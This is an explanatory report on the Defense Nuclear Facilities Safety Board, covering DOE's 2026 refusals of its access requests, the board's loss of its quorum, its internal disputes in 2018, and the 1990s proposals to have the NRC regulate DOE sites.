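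| "Deep dives" on planned building upgrades | Meeting | Refused, May 19 and June 2 | Pre-decisional; mostly about other kinds of facility |
| Council that plans the Nevada underground experiments | Meeting | Refused, June 2 | An "internal review" |
| Reports from two Nevada managers, and start-up notices | Report | Stopped January 29, later sent with redactions | Removed material on other facilities |
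| Schedule of safety basis work in Nevada | Schedule | Stopped, later sent with redactions | Removed material on other facilities |
| Y-12 "Weekly Highlights" | Report | Stopped March 26, refused April 13 | Deliberative or pre-decisional |
| Schedule of the Nevada experiments | Schedule | Refused, June 2 | Goes beyond the board's mission |
| Expert reviews behind two safety exemptions at Pantex | Technical review | Refused, June 2 | For internal purposes only |

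All eight denials came from NNSA. The report lists no explicit denials from DOE's cleanup office, although that office helped write the March memorandum. This suggests that the refusals have as much to do with weapons work as with a department-wide view of the law.

Some of the denials limit the board's oversight more than others. NNSA still sends the slides from the safety call, so the staff miss only the discussion. Losing the upgrade meetings matters more, because NNSA uses them to decide which repairs come first, including repairs to equipment that performs a safety function. The board's staff had observed these meetings since NNSA started them a decade ago. The staff also need the schedule of experiments, which shows upcoming hazardous work, to plan their reviews. They last received one in February 2025, before the other denials began.

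The Pantex reviews may matter most. NNSA approved permanent exemptions from the federal safety basis rules for two projects at the warhead plant, one for a secured area called Zone 4 and the other for a new capability for staging material, and its experts wrote technical reviews to support the approvals. The board knows about the exemptions but cannot check why the experts thought them safe.

### The constructive denials

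The law has no category for requests that DOE ignores, so in July the board began counting long-overdue ones as "constructive denials." It listed 17 and described two of them as overtaken by events. The list includes both access requests and reports that DOE owed the board, so not all 17 are refusals of access.

Several of the requests concern draft rules. The staff asked for draft changes to Part 835, the regulation that protects DOE workers from radiation, and for a memorandum to the Secretary about removing one of the regulation's central principles. They also asked, by December 18, 2025, for a list of the regulations that DOE might allow to expire. DOE never sent the list, and the request became moot in May 2026, when DOE issued a rule that put expiry provisions into several regulations.

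The board's staff have also lost access to information they used every day. NNSA has not restored their access to the Nevada databases or to the biweekly meetings on safety bases there, but it has not formally refused to do so. DOE has also finished a special 120-day study of pit production, which the Deputy Secretary ordered in August 2025, but has not given it to the board.

The remaining items are mostly reports that DOE must write by a set date. DOE missed the deadlines for its yearly report on the tritium buildings at Savannah River and its reply to the board's investigation of Pantex. Workers had prompted that investigation by alleging poor quality control in making components that keep nuclear explosives safe. The board found 19 possible improvements and singled out five.

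A third missed report covers the prevention of accidental chain reactions. The Department of Energy (DOE) says it delivered the previous edition in March 2025, with no unsatisfactory ratings, and briefed the board that May. The report includes the number of specialists working on the problem, which would have been useful in 2026. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) reports a GAO finding that DOE's cleanup staff at Hanford fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025. That is a loss of about 31 percent, not the 37 percent in the headline. The counts cover only cleanup staff at one site, so they do not show how many chain-reaction specialists left, there or elsewhere. The board had asked for twice-yearly briefings on workforce changes and got none.

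Staff losses could explain some late reports, but they cannot explain why NNSA removed people from a call they had joined remotely. They also cannot explain why NNSA now blacks out passages in reports it used to send whole, because that takes more work.

### The memorandum of March 10

James McConnell, a senior NNSA operations official, and Greg Sosson, his counterpart in the cleanup office, addressed the memorandum to the managers of DOE's field offices. They wrote, without giving examples, that some of those offices had complained about board staff seeking access beyond what the law allows.

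McConnell and Sosson told the managers to keep cooperating with requests that fit the board's authority, and described four kinds that do not:

- orders to change operations, which the board's staff have no power to give;
- drafts of standards, and other "executive deliberative information";
- facilities that are not nuclear or do no defense work;
- the safety of nuclear weapons.

A manager who believes a request may fall outside the board's authority, or is unsure, must not commit staff to it or hand over the information. The manager tells the board's representative that DOE needs to review the request, then sends it to headquarters and the lawyers. McConnell and Sosson set no deadline for the lawyers to answer. They also wrote that the memorandum "should control" where it conflicts with existing DOE orders, until DOE rewrites those orders.

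These instructions made delay the safe choice for field managers, who would be disobeying them if they shared a document that headquarters later decided to protect. The Nevada field office cited the memorandum often enough that staff from the board and its inspector general's office met with the field office's general counsel on April 16 to discuss what the board called "a recent trend" of denials.

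### The electrical testers at Pantex

Technicians at Pantex use electrical testers when they assemble, take apart or refurbish a warhead. The testers check that certain safety components inside the weapon work, and the plant's safety basis relies on those components. A faulty tester could pass a broken component or send stray current into a device that contains high explosive. The safety basis therefore counts the program that manages the testers as part of the plant's protection against accidents.

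To review the testers, the board's staff asked for 33 documents: 16 from Pantex, 13 from Sandia National Laboratories and four from NNSA headquarters. NNSA cooperated at first and met with the staff at Pantex on January 28 and 29, 2026. The staff met with Sandia on February 10. On March 11, the day after the memorandum was dated, NNSA paused its support, including providing documents, while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. Four months later, NNSA had not told the board its decision, and the board reported to Congress that it could not do the review.

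NNSA has an argument, because the board's functions do not include the safety of the weapons themselves, and a device that checks a warhead's own safety components comes close to that subject. The board would go beyond its functions if it used the review to judge whether those components were well designed.

But McConnell and Sosson left out the next sentence of the law, which lets the board have any weapons information it needs for its work. Congress wrote the exclusion in 1991, the year it brought weapons assembly under the board. If the exclusion covered every risk that comes from handling a warhead, Congress would have given the board Pantex but excluded most of the dangers there from its oversight. The narrower reading makes more sense. Under it, the board leaves the weapon's design alone and looks at whether people can work on the weapon safely, which includes the risk of stray current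 during assembly.

Sosson seems to have understood the board's role in much the same way. Sosson's slides dated April 30, seven weeks into the pause, list "nuclear weapons disassembly" among the board's technical focus areas.

### Who decides what the board may oversee?

The lawyers' dispute is over one clause. Congress told the Secretary to give the board prompt and unfettered access to what the board "considers necessary to carry out its responsibilities." The board stresses "considers necessary," while DOE can stress "responsibilities," because Congress set those and the board cannot enlarge them by declaring something necessary. DOE could properly refuse a request for drawings of a submarine reactor, for example, since the statute excludes naval propulsion. McConnell and Sosson were also right that the board's inspectors cannot order changes at a plant, which the board did not contest.

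Congress let DOE refuse access on only two grounds, a missing clearance and no need for the information, and both apply to individuals. Doubt about jurisdiction is not one of them. McConnell and Sosson cited the section that contains these grounds as proof that DOE may deny information, but did not mention that the grounds apply only to individuals. Congress had rewritten that section in 2019, after DOE claimed in Order 140.1 that it could judge what the board needed.

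DOE could still argue that the board's staff don't need information about subjects outside the board's authority. That argument would work for the submarine reactor, but it is a weak reason to withhold a safety schedule for nuclear facilities in Nevada just because the schedule also covers other buildings.

A court could settle the outer limits of the board's access. The board could bring the question to court by issuing a subpoena, though Lee mentioned no such plan in either letter. Until a court rules, somebody has to hold the disputed document, and DOE keeping it for months is hard to reconcile with "prompt and unfettered" access. Wrongly withholding a report is also a worse mistake than wrongly sharing one. If DOE shares a report on an ordinary warehouse, people with clearances waste an hour on something they may not be allowed to publish, but if it withholds one on a plutonium building,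 nobody outside the department may ever learn of the mistake.

The redactions are the hardest issue to judge. The board has no authority over non-nuclear buildings, and DOE may have good reasons to limit who reads about them. But a nuclear facility can depend on a non-nuclear one, as when a plutonium building's sprinklers draw their water from a pump house. When NNSA removes every passage about "non-DNF" (non-defense-nuclear) facilities, its staff decide which connections matter before the board's engineers can look for them. DOE could reduce this problem by sending the full reports and objecting only if the board tried to oversee the pump house for reasons unrelated to the plutonium building.

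### Drafts and the claim of executive privilege

McConnell and Sosson also barred field offices from giving the board draft standards, arguing that it may review only those "currently applicable." The statute says the term "standards" includes "applicable" orders, regulations and requirements, so the term may cover other documents too. The word "currently" does not appear in the statute.

The stronger objection comes from the 2019 ban on publishing deliberative information, which GAO took as confirmation that the board may receive such information. DOE acknowledged this in the 2024 guide to its own order.

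DOE's practical concern is that officials will write less frankly if outsiders read their drafts. Congress addressed that concern by requiring secrecy. The memorandum also invokes the privileges of the president and the Secretary, but that claim would be stronger for advice to the president than for a draft radiation rule. McConnell and Sosson themselves described the board as a body "within the executive branch," so sharing a draft with the board keeps it inside the branch whose privilege they want to protect.

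NNSA has interpreted "draft" broadly. It stopped sending the board the weekly report from Y-12, a uranium plant, because the report contained deliberative or pre-decisional material. Such a report may include a few sentences about pending decisions, but NNSA could have marked those as confidential instead of withholding the whole report.

### The claim that the board has too few members

Some career officials at DOE also said that the department need not reply to the board while the board lacks a quorum, according to Lee's April letter. Lee replied that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. She added that delegations already covered some of the chairperson's powers, and that the staff could exercise certain board functions.

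The officials could argue that if "the board" must consider information necessary, one member cannot make that judgment. Whether the delegations solve that problem depends on the board's own law. But DOE's conduct weakens the argument, because the board had lacked a quorum since January 2025 and DOE still answered dozens of its requests during the rest of that fiscal year. The argument is also absent from the March memorandum. Some officials seem to have adopted it only after the requests were overdue.

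### DOE's account of its cooperation

DOE has described the relationship in much friendlier terms. It reported to Congress in May 2026 that it had provided the board with more than 3,000 documents in fiscal 2025, and Sosson's slides gave that figure as the usual yearly number.

The figures are probably accurate, and they show that DOE had not cut off the board's access. But fiscal 2025 ended on September 30, just before requests at NNSA's sites began to fail, so the report covers cooperation before the dispute. The report to Congress also describes Order 140.1A as governing DOE's dealings with the board, although two months earlier McConnell and Sosson had told field offices to follow their memorandum wherever it conflicted with the order.

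A count of documents also gives little indication of which ones are missing. Much of what DOE and NNSA withheld concerns future work, including draft rules, plans for pit production, schedules of experiments, and priorities for repairs. The board has had its clearest influence before DOE settles a design or an analysis, and it needs this kind of information to intervene that early. DOE could keep sending 3,000 documents a year and still leave the board to comment on decisions DOE had already made.

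In April, Lee wrote that "recent productive engagements" had encouraged her and that she hoped to resume regular talks with DOE's leaders. DOE met two reporting requirements between January and April, and had met a total of three by July.

### Faster production and the rewriting of safety rules

The refusals came while DOE was trying to build weapons faster and changing its safety rules. The board says NNSA has called for a culture of urgency and a "production-focused mindset" in pit work. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee voted 44 to 12 for a defense bill that would authorize $32.76 billion for NNSA in fiscal 2027, up from $26 billion the year before, according to Defense Daily's *Fiscal '27 NDAA Advances Out Of HASC*.

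DOE calls the rewriting of its rules Project Velocity. On March 17, 2026, the board wrote to the Secretary that it understood the project might include revising many DOE directives. DOE had stopped circulating drafts through its established system, which let its own experts and the board comment. The board asked for the drafts and a briefing within 30 days and received neither. The board has announced its planned reviews each year since 2018, and this was the first time it could not say which standards it would examine.

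The board did list what had become of the 11 reviews it had worked on the year before:

| Outcome by March 2026 | Reviews | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Issued with most of the staff's suggestions | 2 | Explosives safety; warhead safety studies |
| Issued despite the board's concerns | 1 | Quality assurance |
| Canceled | 1 | NNSA headquarters reviews of nuclear safety |
| Still under discussion between the staffs | 1 | Estimating releases of radioactive material |
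| Not issued, with no date given | 6 | Facility safety; safety bases; emergency planning; safety in design; risk assessment; plutonium storage |

Both successes date from before May 2025. DOE's staff had already accepted the board's suggestions on several of the six unfinished documents. DOE's pause in work on directives seems to have mainly affected changes the board wanted, since DOE was meanwhile preparing the new revisions that worried the board.

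NNSA removed one of DOE's own checks in December 2025, when it canceled the directives behind reviews by its chief of defense nuclear safety. For almost two decades, that official had reviewed how well NNSA's field offices oversaw nuclear safety, usually every two years. NNSA had relied on the official to carry out a commitment it made under Recommendation 2004-1, on federal oversight of dangerous operations. The board had closed that recommendation in 2014, so the change did not appear on the list of open recommendations that Congress receives. In its May 2026 report, DOE still assured Congress of its "multi-layered oversight."

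On January 9, 2026, a Secretarial memorandum approved changes to Part 835. The title of a memorandum that the board's staff requested refers to eliminating ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable," from all of DOE's directives and regulations. ALARA requires employers to reduce radiation doses below the legal limit where they reasonably can. Supporters of the change can argue that it leads sites to spend heavily on avoiding trivial doses. Without ALARA, an employer could leave a worker's dose just under the limit even if a cheap shield would cut it in half. The board could have advised the Secretary on that tradeoff if it had seen the draft.

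DOE also rewrote its safety orders for new commercial reactors in the fall and winter of 2025 and shared them with the companies involved before the public could see them, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026). The board does not oversee those reactors, but DOE handled this separate set of rules in the same private way. A spokesperson told NPR that DOE was "committed to the highest standards of safety."

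The Arms Control Association believes that Project Velocity's purpose "appears to be to weaken safety regulations and oversight." The timing is consistent with DOE denying the board access in order to hide the new rules, but does not prove it. Officials who sincerely think the board has overreached would also issue such a memorandum, and DOE's lawyers held similar views in 2018, before the current production push. Whatever the motive, the board has lost access to the rules while they are changing most.

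### What has happened since July 2026

No public reply from the Secretary to the April letter or the July report has been found. In July, the trade press article *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*, from Exchange Monitor, described DOE as "very tight-fisted" with information. On August 10 the board's staff met SRS Watch, a local watchdog group in South Carolina. The group's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026) then accused DOE of breaking the law. The statute strongly supports the accusation on draft rules, but the courts have not ruled on the outer limits of the board's authority, so that part of the accusation remains unsettled.

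The same post quotes a *Seattle Times* investigation of August 13, which reported that DOE had relaxed some of its safety standards that year, including limits on radiation exposure. Senator Patty Murray of Washington told the newspaper that workers near Hanford "deserve unobstructed safety oversight." Murray is the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, which helps set DOE's budget. This gives her more influence than most of the board's defenders, though her party is in the minority.

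On November 12, Joyce Connery, who chaired the board from 2021 to 2025, joined two activists for a public briefing on the dispute. On November 23, Neugeboren (2026) wrote about the denials in Nevada in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, covering the redacted reports, the schedules of hazardous work and the databases.

Congress ended the last dispute over access with a defense bill in December 2019, and it could use the fiscal 2027 bill to address this one. *Defense Daily*'s report on the House committee's vote covered NNSA's funding, and it is unclear whether either chamber has proposed anything on the board's access. The law already includes a duty to cooperate, so a new provision would have to do more than repeat it. Congress could set a deadline for answering requests, or treat a missed deadline as a denial that the Secretary must explain. The board's next report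 on denials is due in January 2027.

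## Can the board do its work without members?

The board's staff can still inspect plants, question the Department of Energy (DOE) and publish what they find, but the board can't issue recommendations without a quorum. It lost its quorum in January 2025 and has had one member, Patricia Lee, since October 18 of that year. The vacancies came from a retirement and an expired term, not from presidential firings, and the White House sent the Senate no replacements.

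### Independence on paper

Congress set up the board as an "independent establishment in the executive branch." Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, each party is limited to three seats, and members may not work for DOE or its contractors or have significant financial ties to them. Each member has one vote and the same right to information as the chairperson. Since 2019 the National Academy of Sciences has had to keep a list of qualified candidates, though the president does not have to choose from it.

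The president also picks the chairperson, who runs the staff and the spending. Members have five-year terms, but Congress put no limit on the president's power to remove them early. At many other independent agencies, a president needs a reason such as neglect of duty. In 1958 the Supreme Court inferred that kind of protection for members of a war claims commission, whose law did not mention removal, because they decided cases much as judges do. The board does not decide cases, so its members would have trouble making the same argument.

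The board prepares its own budget request, separate from DOE's, so the Secretary of Energy cannot cut it. The White House can, and its budget office also approves the size of the staff. The White House has left the board almost without members, but it has not tried to deprive the board of money for its staff. Its request for fiscal 2027 is larger than what Congress provided for 2026.

Congress tried to stop presidents from leaving seats vacant. Within 180 days after a member's term ends, the president must either nominate someone or send the Senate Armed Services Committee a report that explains why not and gives a plan for doing so in the next 90 days. If the president still hasn't nominated anyone by then, another report is due at least every 90 days. A president who sends these reports on time can leave a seat empty indefinitely without breaking the law. For the seat that came open in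 October 2025, the first deadline fell on April 16, 2026, and it is unclear whether the White House sent a report.

### The quorum and the one-year rule

The board needs three members for a quorum. Until December 2022, it could take almost no formal action with fewer. Congress then allowed the chairperson to use the board's main powers for up to one year without a quorum, after consulting another member.

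Recommendations and investigations have stricter conditions. The chairperson must tell the congressional defense committees that the board has lost its quorum, wait 30 days, and get the other member's agreement. The committees must also hear about each recommendation or investigation within 30 days.

A member resigned in October 2023, leaving two, and the board had no quorum until July 2024, according to GAO. The board issued its most recent recommendation, on moving radioactive material around Los Alamos, in January 2024. The recommendation apparently came from the two remaining members, under a power to act without a quorum that Congress had created 13 months earlier.

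Congress also made it harder for members to stay after their terms end. They could previously stay until a successor took office, and in the fall of 2018 three of the four members were serving on expired terms. Since December 2020, a member has had to leave when the term ends unless the departure would cause the board to lose its quorum. That exception can keep a board of three from dropping to two, but it doesn't help a board of two, which already lacks a quorum.

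Board officials told GAO that Congress made the change to push out members who were not working well together. By 2025 every member who had served during the 2018 feuds was gone, so in that sense the change worked. But the officials also said it would be hard to bring in new members as fast as old ones left.

### The chairman who proposed abolishing the board

In June 2017 the board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, wrote privately to the White House budget director and proposed abolishing the board or, failing that, shrinking it. The Trump administration was looking for ways to cut the federal workforce. Sullivan called the board a relic of the Cold War and argued that it duplicated safety work DOE already did. His letter became public that October, and he left the board early in 2018.

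Sullivan had a point about duplication, since DOE had far more safety staff than the board. But Congress had created the board because DOE's safety offices answered to the same Secretary who needed the weapons. His proposal would have restored that arrangement to save about $31 million a year.

A panel of the National Academy of Public Administration concluded "unequivocally" in its *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Organizational Assessment* (2018) that the board's mission was as important as ever. Its reasons included rising weapons production, old buildings, and the departure of experienced DOE workers. The panel also warned that people can grow careless when production stays quiet for long periods.

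DOE officials were harsher about the board's recent work. They told the panel that its written products "nibble around the edges of safety," and that the board often raised problems that the two staffs had already settled informally. But they wanted a better board, one whose members would talk with them regularly about the biggest risks ahead. Contractors at Los Alamos and Savannah River said they valued the board's advice.

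Sullivan was not the only member with doubts. When the panel interviewed members in 2018, after he had left, their views of the board's oversight still ranged from "critical and necessary" to an extra layer of bureaucracy.

### A divided board

The panel found that members did not trust one another and rarely talked about the issues that divided them. They held three business meetings in 2017 and none in the first nine months of 2018. In May 2018 DOE staff and contractors traveled to Washington to brief the members on safety at Savannah River, at a meeting planned more than a month ahead. Two of the four members did not attend, although they were reportedly in the building.

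Members did most of their business in writing. The technical staff drafted a report on a safety issue, and each member marked it up without seeing the others' comments. The staff then had to combine the comments, even when they conflicted. If the draft changed a lot, they sent it around again. This could take months. Members chose this method partly because the Sunshine Act barred them from debating substantive matters as a group in private.

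Some disputes were about the limits of the board's authority. In 2017 a member objected to a line in the staff's work plan about a possible review of explosives safety, a subject the board had often examined. An employee warned that cutting the line would narrow the board's mission. The members would not discuss that question and insisted that the staff follow the editing procedure. The staff eventually reworded the line to refer to one facility, which postponed the argument.

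The most damaging decision concerned Part 830, DOE's main nuclear safety regulation. DOE at first offered the board one week to review its proposed changes before publishing them. The White House office that reviews regulations offered to delay the rule and give the board 90 days. The members rejected the offer in a vote and commented later, along with the public. In 2020 the board issued a recommendation objecting to the same changes, but by then DOE was much more committed to them.

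The board sent DOE an average of 221 public documents a year from 1994 to 2006, and 57 a year from 2013 to 2017. The panel blamed the drop mostly on disagreement among members. Members acknowledged that they disagreed about when a problem deserved a recommendation, but the panel's explanation is too simple. Members pointed out that they also had fewer staff and had begun to combine several reviews in one letter, and the number of documents is a poor measure of their value.

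The feuding hurt the staff. In a 2017 survey of federal employees, the board ranked last among 28 small agencies, down from near the top in 2011. Only a quarter of the board employees who responded said they respected its senior leaders. Between 2012 and 2018, 46 technical employees left, 14 of them with doctorates.

The rules seem to have been at fault as well as the four members, because a consultant had described much the same behavior in 2014, when the membership was partly different. GAO reported that after Congress let members confer privately, the board relied less on written votes, and a score for employee engagement and satisfaction rose from about 39 out of 100 in 2017 to 70 in 2024. New members and a new executive director probably helped too, so it's hard to say how much the rule change did.

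### The plan to cut the staff in 2018

The members' worst moment that year came on August 15, 2018. With the assessment well under way, they voted three to one for acting chairman Bruce Hamilton's plan to cut and move the staff.

| | Before | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized staff | 117 | 79 |
| Authorized staff at headquarters | 107 | 61 |
| Resident inspectors | 10 | 18 |
| Field offices in Albuquerque and Las Vegas | None | Two |

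The board had only about 94 people at the time, so cutting to 79 would have meant losing roughly one in six of its actual staff, rather than the one in three that the official figures imply.

The plan had some merit. DOE officials and contractors generally thought well of the resident inspectors, and five sites, including Sandia and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, would have gained full-time coverage. But inspectors still need specialists to check earthquake calculations and the assumptions in safety analyses, and Hamilton wanted to cut mostly those specialists' jobs at headquarters.

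His process was harder to defend. The member who voted no said he had given her little notice and had not properly consulted her. The Academy's panel found no data or detailed analysis behind the numbers. Members had told the panel they would use its report to guide any reorganization, and Hamilton could not explain why he acted a few weeks before it was due. The panel was also puzzled that members would cut their own staff while protesting, rightly, that DOE's new order on access would reduce their oversight.

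Hamilton had not consulted Congress either. Watchdog groups took their objections there, and on September 21, 2018, a spending law barred the board from using its money to carry out the plan.

Hamilton's proposal for an executive director to run daily operations did survive. The panel also recommended one, and Congress required the post in December 2019. The first director resigned in August 2022, and the members did not hire another until December 2023. A month later, the chair signed the memorandum delegating functions to the new director, which mattered once the members began to leave.

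### From five members to one

The board last had all five members in 2017.

| Year | Fewest members at any time in the year |
|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2019–2022 | 3 |
| 2023–2024 | 2 |
| 2025–2026 | 1 |

The figures through 2024 come from GAO. Seats emptied under presidents of both parties, and nuclear-news blames both for not filling them.

Part of the problem is that a new term starts when the old one expires, even if the seat is empty, so any delay in filling it shortens the next member's time. The two members GAO interviewed in 2025 said it had taken more than a year to get from nomination to confirmation. One of them arrived nearly two years into a five-year term. A member can serve a second term only if the Senate confirmed them more than two years into the first, so this member narrowly missed qualifying for one. Three years is a short time to learn the complex and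 see a recommendation through, since the board has typically taken five years to close one.

Joyce Connery, the chair, left in January 2025, and the board dropped to two members, Thomas Summers and Lee. Under the one-year rule, they could have issued a recommendation from late March at the latest, but they did not. They did close old recommendations and send DOE letters with reporting requirements. So the missing quorum doesn't fully explain why there were no recommendations in 2025.

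Summers's term was due to end on October 18. In the eight days before that, he and Lee sent three more letters with reporting requirements, on the plutonium building at Los Alamos, waste containers at Hanford, and a safety investigation. On October 17 they wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that Summers would delegate some of his authority when he left, including the power to issue reporting requirements without a quorum, and that the staff would keep working. The board attached a list of what DOE still owed.

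A month later, the board's inspector general wrote in *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (NRC OIG, 2025) that the lack of a quorum "hinders the Board's ability to exercise its full authority." He also noted that the Senate had received no nominations.

### What one member and a staff can do

What the board can do depends on how many members it has and how long it has been without a quorum.

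| Action | Three or more members | Two members, first year without a quorum | One member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a recommendation | Yes | Yes, if both agree | No |
| Start a formal investigation | Yes | Yes, if both agree | No |
| Approve a new executive director or general counsel | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Hold a public hearing | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Issue a reporting requirement | Yes | Yes | Staff, under a delegation DOE could dispute |
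| Review safety documents, inspect sites, publish reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The one-year rule would have run until January 2026, but it stopped being useful when Summers left, because Lee had no one to consult or agree with her. The year is now over, so adding a second member would not restore the rule. The president and the Senate would have to fill two seats before the board could issue another recommendation.

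The biggest loss is the board's power to take an imminent or severe threat directly to the president. If the staff found such a threat, Lee could telephone the White House or write to the committees, and they might well listen, but no one would have to answer her.

The ordinary procedure also cannot be completed. If a Secretary refused a recommendation now, the board would have no members to reaffirm it, so the Secretary would never have to make a final decision or report one to Congress.

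It is less clear whether the board can hold hearings without a quorum. Board officials told GAO that it could not, but Congress has always let "a lesser number" of members hold them, and one member is fewer than the three needed for a quorum. The officials may have meant that members must first vote to call a hearing. Subpoenas depend on having a chairperson, and the board may not have one. Neugeboren calls Lee the chair, but in April 2026 Lee herself pointed to delegations covering the chairperson's powers, which suggests that the post may be vacant.

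I think a hearing would be worth trying. Lee could invite DOE officials to explain in public why they have withheld documents, and if they stayed away, their absence would make the news.

Most of the board's daily work does not require a vote. Resident inspectors still write weekly reports from five sites, and engineers write monthly reports on the others. The staff have continued a long review of emergency planning for the tritium buildings at Savannah River. The executive director hires and supervises employees and divides the work among them. The agency could run this way for years, at least until the executive director or general counsel leaves, because the chairperson needs the board's approval to appoint a successor.

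The staff cannot replace the members' standing, though. Members are presidential appointees and recognized experts, so a Secretary has reason to take their calls. Board officials told GAO they feared DOE would take their letters less seriously without a full board. DOE officials told GAO that the number of members made no difference to their daily dealings with the board, but within a year some career officials at DOE were citing the missing quorum as a reason not to reply.

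### Whether the staff can still require a report

The board can bind the Secretary only through reporting requirements, so whether it can still do so without members depends on whether Summers could delegate the power to issue them to the staff.

The staff argues that Congress allowed the chairperson to use the board's powers during the first year without a quorum, and that Summers delegated one of them while he still held it. A power to demand information is also modest, since DOE loses only some time by complying.

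There is a substantial case that the board cannot impose reporting requirements without members. Congress expressly let the chairperson delegate administrative functions, such as hiring, organizing and spending, but reporting requirements are not among them. Summers's own authority to act for the board was temporary, and it is hard to see how a delegation could outlast it. Board officials seemed to accept this before he left, when they told GAO that after a year without a quorum the agency could essentially offer DOE only nonbinding advice. Recommendations have never been binding, so the officials presumably meant that the agency would lose the power to impose reporting requirements.

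Decisions about the National Labor Relations Board, a five-member agency that also needs three members for a quorum, support both answers. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that two of its members could not exercise powers that a larger board had delegated to a group of three. In 2026, soon after it regained its quorum, the labor board decided that its regional directors may keep using delegated authority if the quorum lapses again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). But those directors got their authority from a full board, under a law that expressly allowed it, while the safety board's staff got theirs from one departing member.

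DOE therefore has a respectable argument for ignoring new requirements from the staff, but not for ignoring older ones. On October 17, 2025, DOE still owed the board reports or briefings under seven letters from that summer and fall. The board sent all seven while it had two members and was within its first year without a quorum. Lee's arrival or departure does not change what DOE owes under those letters.

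### Presidential control of independent agencies

In 2025 and 2026 the courts expanded presidents' control over independent agencies. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump's removal of a labor board member stand during her lawsuit. That December the federal appeals court in Washington held that Congress cannot stop a president from removing labor board members without cause. As of April 2026, according to Mondaq, the Supreme Court had heard but not yet decided a case on whether to overrule its 1935 decision protecting Federal Trade Commission members from removal without cause.

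These cases change little for the safety board's members, who never had written protection from removal. But if Congress cannot protect members of the labor board from removal, it probably cannot strengthen the safety board by protecting its members either.

An executive order Trump issued in February 2025 may matter more in practice. It bars executive branch employees from advancing a legal position, as the position of the United States, that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. The board is in the executive branch and follows such orders. That same month it withdrew a new staffing plan to make it comply with another order, on diversity programs. If the attorney general adopted DOE's view of what the board may see, the board's lawyers might have to stop arguing otherwise. There is no public sign that this has happened.

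For now, the president's most effective power over the board is the power to nominate members, which he can use by leaving seats empty. The vacancies are at least partly a choice, as a comparison with the labor board shows. The labor board had also lost its quorum, but two new members took office in January 2026, and the White House sent the Senate two more nominations in April. No nomination to the safety board has come to light since the inspector general checked in November 2025.

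If no new member joins, the board will have no members once Lee's term ends. Based on the start date GAO gives, that will be in the fall of 2027. She can't be reappointed, and she can't stay past her term to preserve a quorum because the board no longer has one.

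## Would a regulator with binding powers have done better?

A regulator with binding powers would probably have gotten more repairs finished than the board did, and DOE would have found it harder to withhold information from it. It would also have cost several times as much, and it might have delayed weapons work. In the late 1990s DOE planned to have the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulate its sites, but it dropped the plan before anyone had tried it at a weapons plant. The best evidence comes from New Mexico, which regulates hazardous waste at two weapons sites, and from Britain, where a civilian agency licenses the factory that makes the country's warheads.

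### The 1995 committee

In February 1994 Representative George Miller of California introduced a bill to require NRC licenses for all new DOE weapons and research facilities. The board's chairman, John Conway, testified against it, and the bill died in committee. In January 1995 Secretary of Energy Hazel O'Leary announced an advisory committee on external regulation, whose 25 members came from federal and state government and the private sector (Department of Energy, 1995). One co-chair, John Ahearne, was a former NRC chairman who had told Congress the year before that the NRC should regulate the weapons sites. The other, Gerard Scannell, had run the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety.

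That December, the committee concluded that outside agencies should regulate essentially every aspect of safety at DOE's nuclear sites. It argued that DOE could not credibly both pursue its mission and police its own safety, and that secrecy had made the conflict worse. It called the contamination at the sites "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed." Offenhauer recounts that the committee also faulted the board for its small size and lack of enforcement powers.

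Under the committee's scheme, OSHA would protect workers, except where its rules might interfere with nuclear safety measures, such as preventing accidental chain reactions. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states would keep their environmental powers. The members could not agree on who should regulate nuclear safety, so they offered either the NRC, with the board's resources added, or a larger board with regulatory powers.

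Joseph DiNunno, a board member who sat on the committee, refused to endorse the report, though he agreed with more of it than his dissent suggests. In *Statement by Joseph J. DiNunno* (1995), he accepted that DOE no longer had any reason in principle to regulate itself, except at some of the defense facilities that support the stockpile. He pointed out that most of the contamination dated from before 1980, and that environmental laws had since ended self-regulation for much of the cleanup. He objected that nobody had weighed the benefits of further regulation against its cost. He also expected more litigation if states could set their own nuclear safety standards and citizens could sue DOE directly. If DOE had to have a regulator, he preferred an enlarged board to the NRC.

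DiNunno was right about the history, but his exception covered some of the very facilities that the board had been created to watch.

DOE at first accepted the committee's advice. Grumbly (1996), the acting Under Secretary, told the board he would lead a task force to plan the move to outside regulation. By December 1996 his group had narrowed the choice to two plans. In one, the NRC and the board would divide the sites permanently, at a combined cost of $50 million to $60 million a year. In the other, the NRC would take over everything in about ten years and absorb the board's remaining staff, at a cost of $150 million to $200 million a year. O'Leary chose the second. DOE's staff estimated that complying with it would cost the department another $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion over more than a decade.

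### The trial inspections

O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, wanted a trial first. In November 1997 DOE and the NRC agreed on a program of "simulated regulation," in which NRC staff would judge DOE facilities by the standards they thought appropriate, without any power to enforce them. The agencies planned to cover six to ten facilities in two years but finished only three: Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical center at Oak Ridge, and a storage pool for spent fuel at Savannah River.

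The trial deliberately left out defense facilities. Its sites had all volunteered and were generally simpler than the rest, as a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official conceded in the agency's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999).

The NRC's staff wrote a mock license for Berkeley and found no significant safety problems there. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, NRC chairman Dicus (1999) told Congress that nothing in the trials would prevent the NRC from regulating similar non-defense sites, and that the three facilities would need few changes. OSHA found more to correct. Its inspectors counted 75 violations at Oak Ridge, 54 of them serious, and calculated a simulated fine of $75,000. OSHA officials said they would expect similar results at a commercial site of that size.

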